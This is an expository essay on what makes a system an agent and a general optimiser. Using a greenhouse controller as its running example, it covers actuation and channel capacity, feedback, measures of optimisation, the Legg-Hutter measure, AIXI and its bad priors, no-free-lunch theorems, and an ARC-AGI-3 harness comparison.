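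The differences between the three theories arguably don't matter to someone building a greenhouse controller. The weather doesn't depend on the controller's act or on its code, and nobody heats the greenhouse in advance based on a prediction of what the controller will do, so all three theories recommend opening the vents. They also agree on most ordinary decisions. A system could be extremely good at engineering, medicine or chess without having a position on Newcomb's problem, just as people can.

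The reply is weaker where other systems predict the agent or run the same code. Suppose a thousand greenhouses use identical controllers on one power line, which fails if more than 600 fans run at once. On a hot day, each controller decides whether to run its own fan and treats the others as fixed. One fan almost never determines whether the line fails, so every controller switches its fan on and the line fails. A controller that considered what would happen if all the copies followed the same rule might run its fan with probability 1/2, so that about 500 ran at once. Designers who foresee the problem can write that rule into the code without resolving the dispute between the theories, but a controller that has to work out its own rule needs some account of what its choice affects.

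## Actuation and where the agent ends

A controller that can rank outcomes, forecast the weather and work out what the vents would do still needs a motor to change anything. The motor is one channel of actuation. Channels differ in range (how many different changes the outputs can cause), reach (how much of the world those changes affect) and reliability (how often an output has its usual effect).

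MacDermott and colleagues make a similar distinction between an agent's options and its influence. A thermostat can only set its heater, while most people can choose among many physical and verbal actions. One proposed measure of influence is causal channel capacity, the largest amount of information that the choice of action can carry into the outcome:

C = max_{P(a)} Σ_a P(a) Σ_o P(o | do(a)) · ln [ P(o | do(a)) / P(o) ]

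where P(o) is the average of P(o | do(a)) over the actions. Greenhouse vents that always obey have a capacity of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the motor reverses one command in five, the capacity falls to 0.19. If the vents have four positions and no temperature can come from more than one of them, it rises to ln 4, or 1.39. The measure therefore reflects range and reliability together, but not reach. A switch for a reading lamp and a switch for a city's street lights both have a capacity of 0.69 nats, if the outcome is whether the lights are on.

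### Screens, motors, money and text

| Channel | Range | Reach | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A screen in the greenhouse | Two messages, "open" and "close" | Whoever reads the screen | Depends on the grower |
| A vent motor | Two positions | One greenhouse | High until the motor fails |
| A bank account | Anything for sale | Wherever sellers accept the money | Depends on the sellers |
| Messages to the public | Anything readers are able and willing to do | Every reader | Low for one reader, often high for the total |

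Money has an unusually wide range because it can buy the other kinds of actuation. A controller with a bank account could pay for a better motor, a second greenhouse or somebody to work the vents.

Text that is unlikely to sway any one reader can still have a large and predictable effect if it reaches enough people. Suppose each reader follows a piece of advice with probability 0.01, independently of the others. Among a million readers, about 10,000 will follow it, and the total will nearly always be within 300 of that figure. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a language model's influence depends heavily on whether it interacts only with its developers or with millions of users. The model could be identical in both cases, so actuation depends on a system's surroundings as well as on the system.

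### Whether advice is an act

When the controller only has a screen, the grower turns the handle, but the decision rule gives one reason to count the controller's advice as an act anyway. Suppose the grower follows the screen four days in five and does the opposite on the fifth. Showing "open" then leads to an expected temperature of 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 29 = 25 degrees, and showing "close" leads to 28. A motor that reverses one command in five would give the same figures, so the rule does not distinguish the grower from the motor. People also treat speech as action in everyday life. A manager who tells an assistant to open the vents has done something, even though only the assistant touches the handle.

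The case against counting advice as actuation is that the grower has goals and the motor doesn't. A controller designed to ruin the crop could make the motor shut the vents in a heatwave, but a competent grower would refuse to shut them. Advice can only bring about what some reader is willing to do, and the reader can check it or ask someone else. This is presumably why Dung's dimension of efficacy leaves out effects that go through other people. But the limit is weaker when the reader can't check the advice. A grower who relies on the screen for forecasts may well shut the vents after a false frost warning.

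Some of this disagreement comes from confusing the effect of a message with the reason the system produced it. A contrary grower, for example, might always do the opposite of what the screen recommends. A controller that reports the best position for the vents will keep showing "open", so the grower will keep them closed and the greenhouse will average 29 degrees. A controller that chooses its message by the temperature that results will switch to "close" once it has learned how the grower responds. Both messages affect the greenhouse, but the second controller is using the grower as an actuator, and its advice seems to be an act in the full sense. The first controller's message is more like a published measurement. The predictors of bank runs differed in the same way. There is also a long-running dispute about whether a tool that only displays plans is safer than an agent that carries them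 out, and the answer depends partly on whether the tool chooses what to display by the effect it will have.

### Drawing the boundary

How much actuation a system has also depends on where its boundary lies. The controller alone can only display output on a screen, but the controller and the grower together can also adjust the vents.

One precise way to define a boundary is as a Markov blanket, Judea Pearl's term for a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Someone who knows the values of these variables learns nothing more about one side by observing the other. The controller's blanket consists of its sensor readings and its commands. The controller and the grower together also have a blanket, made up of everything the pair sense and do, and so does the company that owns the greenhouse. The mathematics alone therefore doesn't determine which of these boundaries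 is the agent's.

Where to draw the agent's boundary depends on what one wants to know. Someone predicting whether a company will build more greenhouses should probably count its employees as part of the agent, and perhaps its regular contractors. All of these people should be left out if the question is how much harm the controller could do if every person stopped cooperating with it.

### Feedback

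Sensors can give a system more control with the same actuators. A motor that reverses one command in five leaves the vents in the wrong position 20% of the time. If a sensor reports their position, the controller can detect the error and send the command again. After one retry, the vents are wrong 4% of the time, and the channel capacity rises from 0.19 nats to 0.53.

*Feedback is central to agency* treats this loop as the core of agency. On this view, an agent's behaviour depends on the consequences of that behaviour, so that the agent and its surroundings together move towards a target in a wide variety of environments. A device that only has to work in one known environment does not need the loop. Engineers could program a car with every turn of a precisely known route, but the car would crash as soon as another vehicle got in its way.

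A fixed vent schedule is like that car. If the target is 25 degrees, a schedule that opens the vents every day misses by 6 degrees on average. Suppose a controller with a thermometer replaces the schedule. It starts the day with the vents closed, opens them if the reading is above 25 and closes them if it is below. On a hot day the reading is 36, so the vents open and the temperature falls to 30. On a cool day the reading is 22 and they stay closed. The controller misses by 4 degrees on average, which is as good as one that can see the sky, although it has no information about the weather.

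The thermometer does better than a view of the sky when something unexpected happens. Suppose heat leaking from a boiler next door adds 10 degrees. On a cool day, the temperature inside is now 32 degrees with the vents closed and 28 with them open. A controller that senses only the sky detects a cool day, keeps the vents closed and misses its target by 7 degrees. The controller with the thermometer opens them and misses by 3, even though it has no information about the boiler. It measures the quantity that its goal concerns, so anything that affects that quantity changes the reading.

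*Feedback is central to agency* distinguishes simple rules like this one from systems that also search for a plan. A self-driving car observes the traffic, simulates many plans for the next few seconds or minutes, starts on the best one, and then observes the traffic again. The search is also a feedback process, because it keeps adjusting a candidate plan until the plan works in simulation. Other drivers react to the car, so the simulation also has to account for how the chosen plan will change the traffic.

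But adaptive behaviour doesn't require a search. A tree grows less where something blocks its light, regrows lost limbs and shifts its roots when its water source moves. As far as anyone knows, it runs no internal search, yet *Feedback is central to agency* describes it as more robust than any machine people have built.

### Perception as a fifth capacity

The vent schedule is a strong argument for adding perception to the list of capacities. A controller could have the right goal, know that half of all days are hot, know exactly what the vents do and have a perfect motor, and still miss its target by 6 degrees on average. It predicts as well as its evidence allows, but it has no evidence about today's weather. So a system can fully have all four capacities and perform badly because it lacks perception.

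The opposing argument is that the four capacities already include most of the things "perception" covers. An encyclopedia is a fixed source of information, and using it well is a matter of prediction. A camera that can turn is partly an actuator. Knowing which objects in view are worth watching requires a goal. The same channel also often carries both actions and observations. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* points out that the tools connected to a language model determine both what it can do and what it can observe. In a web search, for example, the model outputs a query and then observes the results.

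The argument for counting sensing as a fifth capacity seems stronger, because goals and actuators don't supply observations. But it may be more useful to treat sensing and actuation as the two directions of a single interface with the world. Any claim about what a system with the four capacities could achieve then has to state both what the system can observe and what it can move.

### Agents assembled from parts

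The parts of an agent don't have to belong to the same person or machine. For instance, one party can supply the goals and another the planning. People already divide the parts in at least four ways. In the table, "awareness" means situational awareness, which includes most of what perception provides.

| Arrangement | What the client supplies | What the other party supplies | Human example |
|---|---|---|---|
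| Planning advisor | Goals, awareness, action | Planning | A coach or therapist, who works from what the client describes |
| Planning oracle | Goals, action | Awareness, planning | A doctor who runs tests and prescribes treatment for the patient to take at home |
| Agentic tool | Goals, the overall plan, awareness of the wider situation | Action, with enough local awareness and planning to deal with problems | An employee who builds a website to a brief |
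| Autonomous agent acting for another | Goals | Awareness, planning, action | A doctor who treats a patient in a coma according to the patient's wishes, or the executor of a will |

A greenhouse could use any of these. A grower who describes the weather to a chatbot and asks what to do has a planning advisor. With its own thermometer and weather feed, the same chatbot becomes a planning oracle. A motorised controller set to hold 25 degrees, which deals with jammed vents and gusts of wind by itself, is an agentic tool. If the owner moves abroad and leaves a system to run the whole business as they would want, that system is an autonomous agent acting for another.

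The client doesn't have to be a full agent. A publicly traded company has a goal, shareholder value, but no mind to pursue it with. Its board of directors supplies the knowledge and plans, and the company then formally acts, for example by appointing a chief executive.

Scaffolding connects the parts and passes information between them. In AI systems, it is software, also called a harness, which might give a language model a written goal, run the code the model writes and return the results. Between people, it can consist of contracts, reports and fees. For an executor or the doctor of an unconscious patient, its main purpose is to ensure the person in charge has good reasons to serve someone else's goals.

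An objection to mixing parts freely is that parts developed together usually work better. For example, what information to gather depends on the goal. Somebody who supplies information to a greenhouse without knowing what the grower wants can't tell whether to measure the sky, the soil or the price of tomatoes. A view of the sky helps a controller that aims for 25 degrees, but not one that only tries to make the house cooler. Often the agent also has to act to get the information, such as by turning a camera, so awareness depends on actuation too. Human vision interprets a scene heavily before the viewer is conscious of it, probably because this is faster than passing on raw images.

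Judging by bureaucracies, separation can be very inefficient, since one office often collects information that another doesn't need. Nobody knows how much of this inefficiency better scaffolding could remove. The four arrangements are therefore less useful for forecasting what people will build than for avoiding the assumption that every AI agent must be a single, indivisible model.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

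In September 2026, a test of one AI model with two harnesses showed how much the connections between parts can matter. The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions that the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Players have to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and plan. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that at each step the player sees the state of the game and submits one of the available actions.

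Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. If people need h actions to complete a level and the system needs a, its score for the level is

S = min(1, (h/a)²)

so, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, a system that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit. Only actions in the game count, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without losing points.

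ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at each setting for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores are 62.7% and 99.9%. The standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models. It lets the model write notes and carry them forward, but the model must select what to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation into a summary that the model can continue from.

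OpenAI had already described the effect of these two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and kept only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the conversation raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it wrote to about a sixth.

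Neither feature gives the model a new action. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking agent*, the guide to its testing software, requires each response to contain exactly one available game action, and context management doesn't make more actions available. The range, reach and reliability of Astra's actions in the games were therefore the same with both harnesses. The harnesses differed in how much the model could remember when it chose an action, and memory isn't part of actuation.

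The gap isn't a clean measure of memory either, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the standard harness also puts them in an unfamiliar situation. The objection about mixed parts is similar, since Astra did best with scaffolding that its own developer had designed for it. The score also combines failure with inefficiency. A system would score about 63% if it completed every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline, or if it played 63% of equally weighted levels perfectly and failed the rest.

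A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of the games. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a harness whose designers built in as much of their own intelligence as possible scored 95.3% on the public games, while a general one with memory and tools for running code scored 5.2%. Astra's result doesn't seem to depend on such built-in knowledge. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to harnesses custom-made for the benchmark, but in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* he accepts general settings available to every customer.

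The model still matters a great deal. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, a difference of 55 points. Changing the harness while keeping the model fixed added another 37. TNW describes what scored 99.9% as an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it observed. Together these programs gave Astra a world model and a feedback loop outside its own network, though none of them was itself a move in the game. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which in effect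 counts both as part of the agent.

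## How the four capacities could produce general optimisation

A language model that writes programs to predict a game and then plays the game has all four capacities, at least within that game. The argument about general optimisation is that a system strong in all four could steer almost any environment towards almost any goal, which is a much stronger claim. Before testing this claim, we need to know what counts as steering and how to tell whether a system can do it in general.

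### Bits of optimisation

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures optimisation by the size of the target that a system hits. Rank all the possible outcomes by preference, count those at least as good as the one that occurred, and divide by the total. This gives the chance that a random pick would have done as well. The amount of optimisation, in bits, is minus the logarithm of that chance:

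bits = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good / number of all outcomes)

Suppose the greenhouse controller aims for 25 degrees and either opens or closes the vents once a day for ten days, which allows 2^10 = 1,024 schedules. If seven days are hot and three are cool, the best schedule opens the vents only on the hot days. A mistake on a cool day adds 4 degrees to the total deviation from the target, and a mistake on a hot day adds 6, so the three next-best schedules each contain one mistake on a cool day. A controller that makes one such mistake has reached one of the best 4 schedules out of 1,024, which is log₂(1,024/4) = 8 bits of optimisation. A perfect schedule scores 10 bits. Leaving the vents open throughout scores 4.2, because 57 schedules do at least as well.

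The bit count describes an outcome and is a poor guide to the effort or intelligence behind it. In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader compared two tasks that each output 10 million binary digits, one where no two neighbouring digits may differ and one where the digits have to play as a pleasant song. Only two strings pass the first test, all zeros and all ones, so producing one of them takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. That is more than the song takes, yet a few lines of code can produce such a string. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who has already spotted the pattern. For someone who had to try strings at random and learned only whether each one passed, it would be the harder task.

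Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account. He can now bring about far less likely outcomes than Einstein could, but he is no more intelligent than before. A low count can also be misleading, because a machine whose only goal is to stop a certain coin landing heads scores at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then rebuilds the solar system to make sure.

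A more basic objection is that the count depends on the probabilities someone assigns to the schedules. Counting schedules treats all 1,024 as equally likely without the controller. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this assumption explicit by using a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action. The number of bits is then minus the logarithm of the default probability of doing at least as well. If a coin would otherwise have set the vents, the controller with one cool-day mistake still scores 8 bits. But if the growers would have set them by hand, and they get 90% of days right, they would have reached one of the best four schedules with probability 0.46, so the same result scores only 1.1 bits.

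The default distribution describes a world without the controller, so understanding the controller doesn't change it. This seems to answer readers who took the objection further and argued that, to someone who knows exactly how the controller works, its results are unsurprising and so wouldn't count as optimisation on this measure. The answer doesn't help us choose between the coin and the growers, but that choice matters less if we only want to compare two controllers on the same task, since no default distribution can reverse the order of their results.

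### Systems that return to a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimisation without a default distribution. An optimising system tends to move from any configuration in a large set, its basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the optimiser and what it acts on, such as the controller and the greenhouse.

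One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts x to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.41421356, though a negative guess would lead to −1.41421356. Similarly, a building crew that finds a wall missing in the morning puts it back. Billiard balls in motion don't recover like this, because nudging one changes where many of them stop.

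The greenhouse controller with a thermometer is an optimising system in this sense, because it reopens the vents if someone forces them shut on a hot day. A fixed schedule that happens to match the weather for ten days scores 10 bits, but it isn't an optimising system, because it wouldn't respond to a disturbance.

Flint's definition also includes a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. The Dovetail group's *Defining optimization* calls such cases boring optimisation, since people usually care about optimisation that is surprising or impressive. Flint treats the difference as one of degree. A barrier would stop the ball, but a robot whose goal was to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over, so a system that includes the robot can recover from more kinds of disturbance.

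Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny change gives it a new target. Changing one number in the greenhouse controller's memory from 25 to 20 makes it aim for 20 degrees, while no tiny change makes a ball roll to a different place. To give a tree a different target, such as leaves of another shape, someone would have to edit the genes in all its cells. Retargetability is especially relevant to generality because it lets a system use the same machinery for many goals, though the system may still work in only one kind of environment.

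### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, propose a measure that covers many goals and many environments together. They define intelligence informally as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then formally as

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^{−K(μ)} · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent's policy.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
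- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ on some fixed computer, the reference machine.
- 2^{−K(μ)} is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

The rewards in an environment define the goal. A greenhouse that rewards cool air and an otherwise identical one that rewards warm air count as two environments, so a policy needs to do well in both to get a high score.

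Suppose there were only three environments: a greenhouse with a 4-bit program, a heating system with a 5-bit program, and chess with a 12-bit program. A chess specialist that gets 1 at chess and 0 elsewhere scores 2^{−12}, or about 0.0002. A mediocre generalist that gets 0.5 in the greenhouse and the heating system and 0 at chess scores 0.5 × (1/16 + 1/32), or about 0.047, nearly 200 times as much. Legg and Hutter expect IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to score lower than a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one. They point out that Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

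The weights express a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and predicts 58. Legg and Hutter think an intelligence measure should reward agents for making the simpler guess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

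Nobody can compute K exactly, so a practical test has to approximate the score, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) explains. The measure also assumes that the agent pursues whatever the environment rewards. A system whose only goal was cool air would score badly in the greenhouse that rewards warmth, even if it could heat the greenhouse. A low score can therefore reflect a fixed goal rather than an inability to optimise.

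### The argument in six premises

With these definitions, the argument from the four capacities to general optimisation can be written as follows:

1. The system ranks outcomes.
2. It predicts accurately across many domains.
3. It also predicts accurately what would follow from each action open to it.
4. It selects the action with the best forecast.
5. Its actions take effect.
6. Nothing in this loop is specific to one domain.

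Therefore, the system can bring about outcomes that it ranks highly in almost any domain.

The premises are of different kinds:

| Premise | Definition or empirical claim | How a real system could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks outcomes | Definition, because bits of optimisation need a ranking | Its preferences could be inconsistent |
| Predicts across domains | Empirical | It could predict weather well and people badly |
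| Predicts the effect of each action | Empirical | It could have learned from confounded records |
| Selects the best forecast | Definition of following the decision rule; whether the system can find the best option is empirical | There could be too many plans to compare |
| Actions take effect | Empirical | The motor could jam |
| Nothing specific to one domain | True of the decision rule; empirical for any system that people build | Its designers could have built in facts about greenhouses |

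The decision rule supports the last premise. To move from greenhouses to medicine, we replace vent positions with doses, temperature with the patient's health, and the probabilities of temperatures with the probabilities of recovery, but we still pick the action with the highest expected utility. A system that could supply the right probabilities in both fields would not need a separate theory of how to act in each.

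If the premises hold perfectly, then by the definition of argmax, no other available action has a higher expected utility than the one the system takes. But the best available action may still not be good. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that games range from fair roulette, which no amount of intelligence can influence, through blackjack to chess. A system could know everything there is to know about a fair roulette wheel and still have no bet it expects to profit from. A greenhouse controller that can only move the vents can't get the temperature below 30 degrees on a hot day. The conclusion follows only if the premise about actions means that they can reach the outcomes in question, as well as that the motor works. Otherwise, we can conclude only that the system does as well as its actions allow.

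The forecasts also have to extend far enough into the future. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then earn a larger reward by sliding down. Over the first two rounds, resting twice earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding earns 0.25. An agent that compares only the next reward will rest forever, even if all its forecasts are right.

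If the argument works, weakening any of the empirical premises should weaken the system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests several ways of making an AI agent safer that fit this pattern. Developers could restrict its knowledge to one field, reduce the scope of its actions or limit how far ahead it plans.

### AIXI

AIXI is a theoretical agent that comes close to satisfying the premises perfectly. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, combined two existing theories to define it. Sequential decision theory finds the best actions if the probabilities are known, and Solomonoff induction provides probabilities if they aren't. For an agent that lives for m steps, the action at step t is

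a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m)

ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m) = Σ_{q : q turns a_1…a_m into e_1…e_m} 2^{−length(q)}

Here e_t is what the agent receives at step t, consisting of an observation and a reward r_t. Each q is a program that takes actions as input and prints observations and rewards, so it is a complete hypothesis about the environment. All four capacities appear in the equation, along with perception and search:

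| Term | What it does | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| r_t + … + r_m | Ranks futures by their total reward | Goal-directedness |
| 2^{−length(q)}, summed over programs that fit the past | Gives each possible future a probability | Prediction |
| ‖ | Separates the actions, which are inputs to the programs, from the percepts they have to explain | Counterfactual reasoning |
| a_t | Goes out to the environment | Actuation |
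| e_t | Comes back from the environment | Perception |
| argmax and the later max terms | Compare every possible plan | None of the four; this is search |

The double bar plays the same role as do( ) in the ordinary decision rule. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that ξ isn't a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. AIXI therefore assigns no probability to its own actions and doesn't treat them as evidence about the environment. In the game with the prize and the frog, it would learn only from what it found in the box, not from having picked that box.

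Suppose AIXI runs the greenhouse for two more days and only two programs fit its experience so far. A 12-bit program describes an ordinary greenhouse, where opening the vents earns a reward of 0.8 and closing them earns 0.2. A 14-bit program describes one where the vents let in hot exhaust, so the rewards are reversed. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the ordinary greenhouse has a probability of 0.8 and the other has 0.2.

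If AIXI opens the vents on the first day, the reward will show it which greenhouse it is in, and it can choose correctly on the second. Its expected total is 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.8) + 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8) = 1.48. Closing the vents first would also show which greenhouse it is in, but the expected total is only 1.12, so AIXI opens them. A plan to open them on both days regardless of the first reward would be worth 1.36. The difference of 0.12 between this plan and AIXI's comes from the later max terms, which choose the best second action given the first reward.

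Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. It has the highest Legg-Hutter score of any policy if the measure and the agent use the same reference machine. This is because ξ is a weighted average of all the environments, so the policy with the highest expected reward under ξ also has the highest weighted sum of rewards across them. This supports the argument from the four capacities, since an agent that has them in ideal form also has the greatest possible general optimisation ability on a reasonable measure. But the support is partly circular, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations.

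AIXI also learns. Leike and Hutter explain that its forecasts of the rewards from its own policy converge on the truth, but its forecasts for actions it doesn't take generally don't. So even an agent with unlimited computing power can predict everything it observes and still not satisfy the premise about the effect of each action.

Nobody can run AIXI, because its sum over programs is uncomputable, like the rest of Solomonoff induction. Even with those probabilities, comparing all possible plans would take far too long. However, Leike and Hutter prove that some computable policies come as close to AIXI's score as we like. For example, if each reward counts half as much as the one before, a table of what AIXI would do in its first 20 steps gets within a millionth of its score, though no one knows how to fill in the table.

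Researchers have built much cruder approximations of AIXI. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues replace most of the planning with predictions of the agent's own future actions. They prove that their theoretical agent eventually does as well as AIXI, so in theory an agent can reach the same ideal performance without AIXI's exhaustive search. A practical approximation of their agent beat an approximation of AIXI in three of five test environments and matched it in the other two.

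### Bad priors

Choosing a different reference machine changes the length of every program, and therefore AIXI's prior (its initial probabilities). In pure prediction, this adds at most a fixed number of errors, so it matters little in the long run. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Leike and Hutter's main example is the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as always leaving the vents closed, they define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. They call this outcome "hell". Some reference machine gives this environment a very high prior probability, say 0.91, and shares the remaining 0.09 among the usual hypotheses.

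Suppose AIXI expects a reward of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it keeps the vents closed. It assigns probability 0.91 to opening them leading to hell, where the reward is 0. Otherwise the reward is at most 1, so the expected reward from opening them is at most 0.09, and AIXI keeps them closed. This doesn't help it learn whether opening them leads to hell, because the environment with hell in it and the ordinary ones make identical predictions as long as the vents stay closed. The ratio of 0.91 to 0.09 therefore never changes, and AIXI could leave the vents closed for its whole life even if opening them would have given a reward of 0.9.

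The same trick works in much simpler settings. If the task is to predict a sequence of binary digits, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing at random. (AIXI does predict well if it cares only about the next reward, since no threat about the future can then deter it.)

Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for agents with a finite lifetime. With this prior, AIXI in the greenhouse would assign equal probability, each day, to the command "open" opening the vents and to it closing them. Every action would then have the same expected reward, so every policy would count as optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, adds a Gödel prior that stops a computable variant of AIXI from taking any actions.

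The Legg-Hutter measure has the same weakness because it also depends on the choice of reference machine. An AIXI agent built for one reference machine can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some choice of machine.

It is hard to dismiss such machines as too strange for anyone to choose, because it is hard to say precisely what makes a machine strange. One proposal requires that the machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. The dogmatic machine with the probabilities above can simulate the standard one with at most 4 extra bits. The program for the reverse simulation can also be short, because its length depends on how complicated the dogma is, and "leave the vents closed" is very simple. We would also still have to choose the standard machine,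 which raises the same problem. Leike and Hutter mention an attempt to find the most natural machines mathematically, which failed because the distribution it was meant to find doesn't exist.

Making the agent explore more would help. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, a policy that adds exploration to AIXI's approach. Its average performance from each point onward approaches the best possible from that point, whatever the reference machine. However, it has to take some actions it considers very likely to be disastrous. It can also meet this standard of performance by falling into a trap, since doing nothing is optimal once there is no way out and no reward.

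These results show that unlimited computation and accurate prediction of everything an agent sees won't necessarily correct its mistakes about actions it never tries. Something else has to correct them, such as exploration, other people's experience or sensible starting assumptions. The results don't refute the argument from the four capacities, because an agent with a dogmatic prior is badly wrong about what would happen if it opened the vents.

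### No free lunch

Some people have argued that no agent could be a general optimiser, whatever its assumptions. They cite David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorems, which show that every search method does equally well on average if all possible problems count equally.

To see why, suppose one vent position, open or closed, is right on each day for three days, and the controller is told afterwards which it was. There are eight possible sequences of right answers. If all eight are equally likely, then after two days on which "open" was right, "open" and "closed" are still equally likely to be right on the third. No controller can average more than 1.5 correct choices out of three. A controller that repeats the previous day's right answer does no better than one that always chooses the opposite.

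Now suppose that the two constant sequences, all open and all closed, have a probability of 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each. The right answer stays the same from one day to the next with probability 2/3. The controller that repeats yesterday's answer averages 1.83 correct choices, and the one that does the opposite averages 1.17. Repeating is better only because the right answer in this world usually stays the same from one day to the next.

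So "general" can't mean "good in every logically possible environment". Leike and Hutter similarly prove that every policy is Pareto optimal if we consider all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. This is because whenever two policies act differently, some environment rewards one of them for the difference and punishes the other.

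Legg and Hutter reply that the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight environments equally. It couldn't, since there is no uniform distribution over infinitely many environments. They allow that someone might prove a more general theorem that limits computable agents, but they knew of none when they wrote. They also argue that the real world has structure, because all the known laws of physics seem to be computable. Yudkowsky argues that an agent also needs orderly preferences, since an agent that ranked the states of an orderly world at random would be as stuck as one with sensible preferences in a random world.

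The reply that real environments have structure seems right. People use the same habits of reasoning in farming, medicine and chess, which would be unlikely if these fields had no exploitable patterns in common. But the existence of structure doesn't guarantee that any particular assumption about it is correct. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Answering "yes" earns the note and answering "no" loses it. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be saying "yes", but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive.

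Legg and Hutter accept that the intelligent player fails in this environment, and require only that good reasoning pays off on average. The premise that nothing in the loop is specific to one domain therefore needs qualifying. The loop depends on assumptions about which patterns are likely to continue, even if it doesn't depend on facts about greenhouses or chess. A system whose assumptions suit our world could be a general optimiser here and worse than useless in some other worlds.

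## What the argument leaves out: search, error and use

In the six-premise argument, good forecasts lead to good choices in one step, written as argmax in the decision rule. In practice, a system must find candidate plans, compare forecasts that all contain errors, and act on the result. It can fail at any of these even if it ranks outcomes, forecasts well and has working motors.

### Finding a plan

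Suppose the greenhouse controller decides every hour whether the vents should be open or closed. A week has 168 hours, so there are 2^168 possible schedules, or about 3.7 × 10^50. Predicting the result of any one schedule is easy, but a computer that evaluated a billion schedules a second would need about 10^34 years to compare them all.

Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't need the best plan, since several will usually be good enough. But good enough plans can still be very rare. Suppose each hour has one right vent position and the grower will accept up to eight wrong hours. About 1.4 × 10^13 schedules are then good enough, but that is only one in every 3 × 10^37, so a controller that tried schedules at random would practically never find one.

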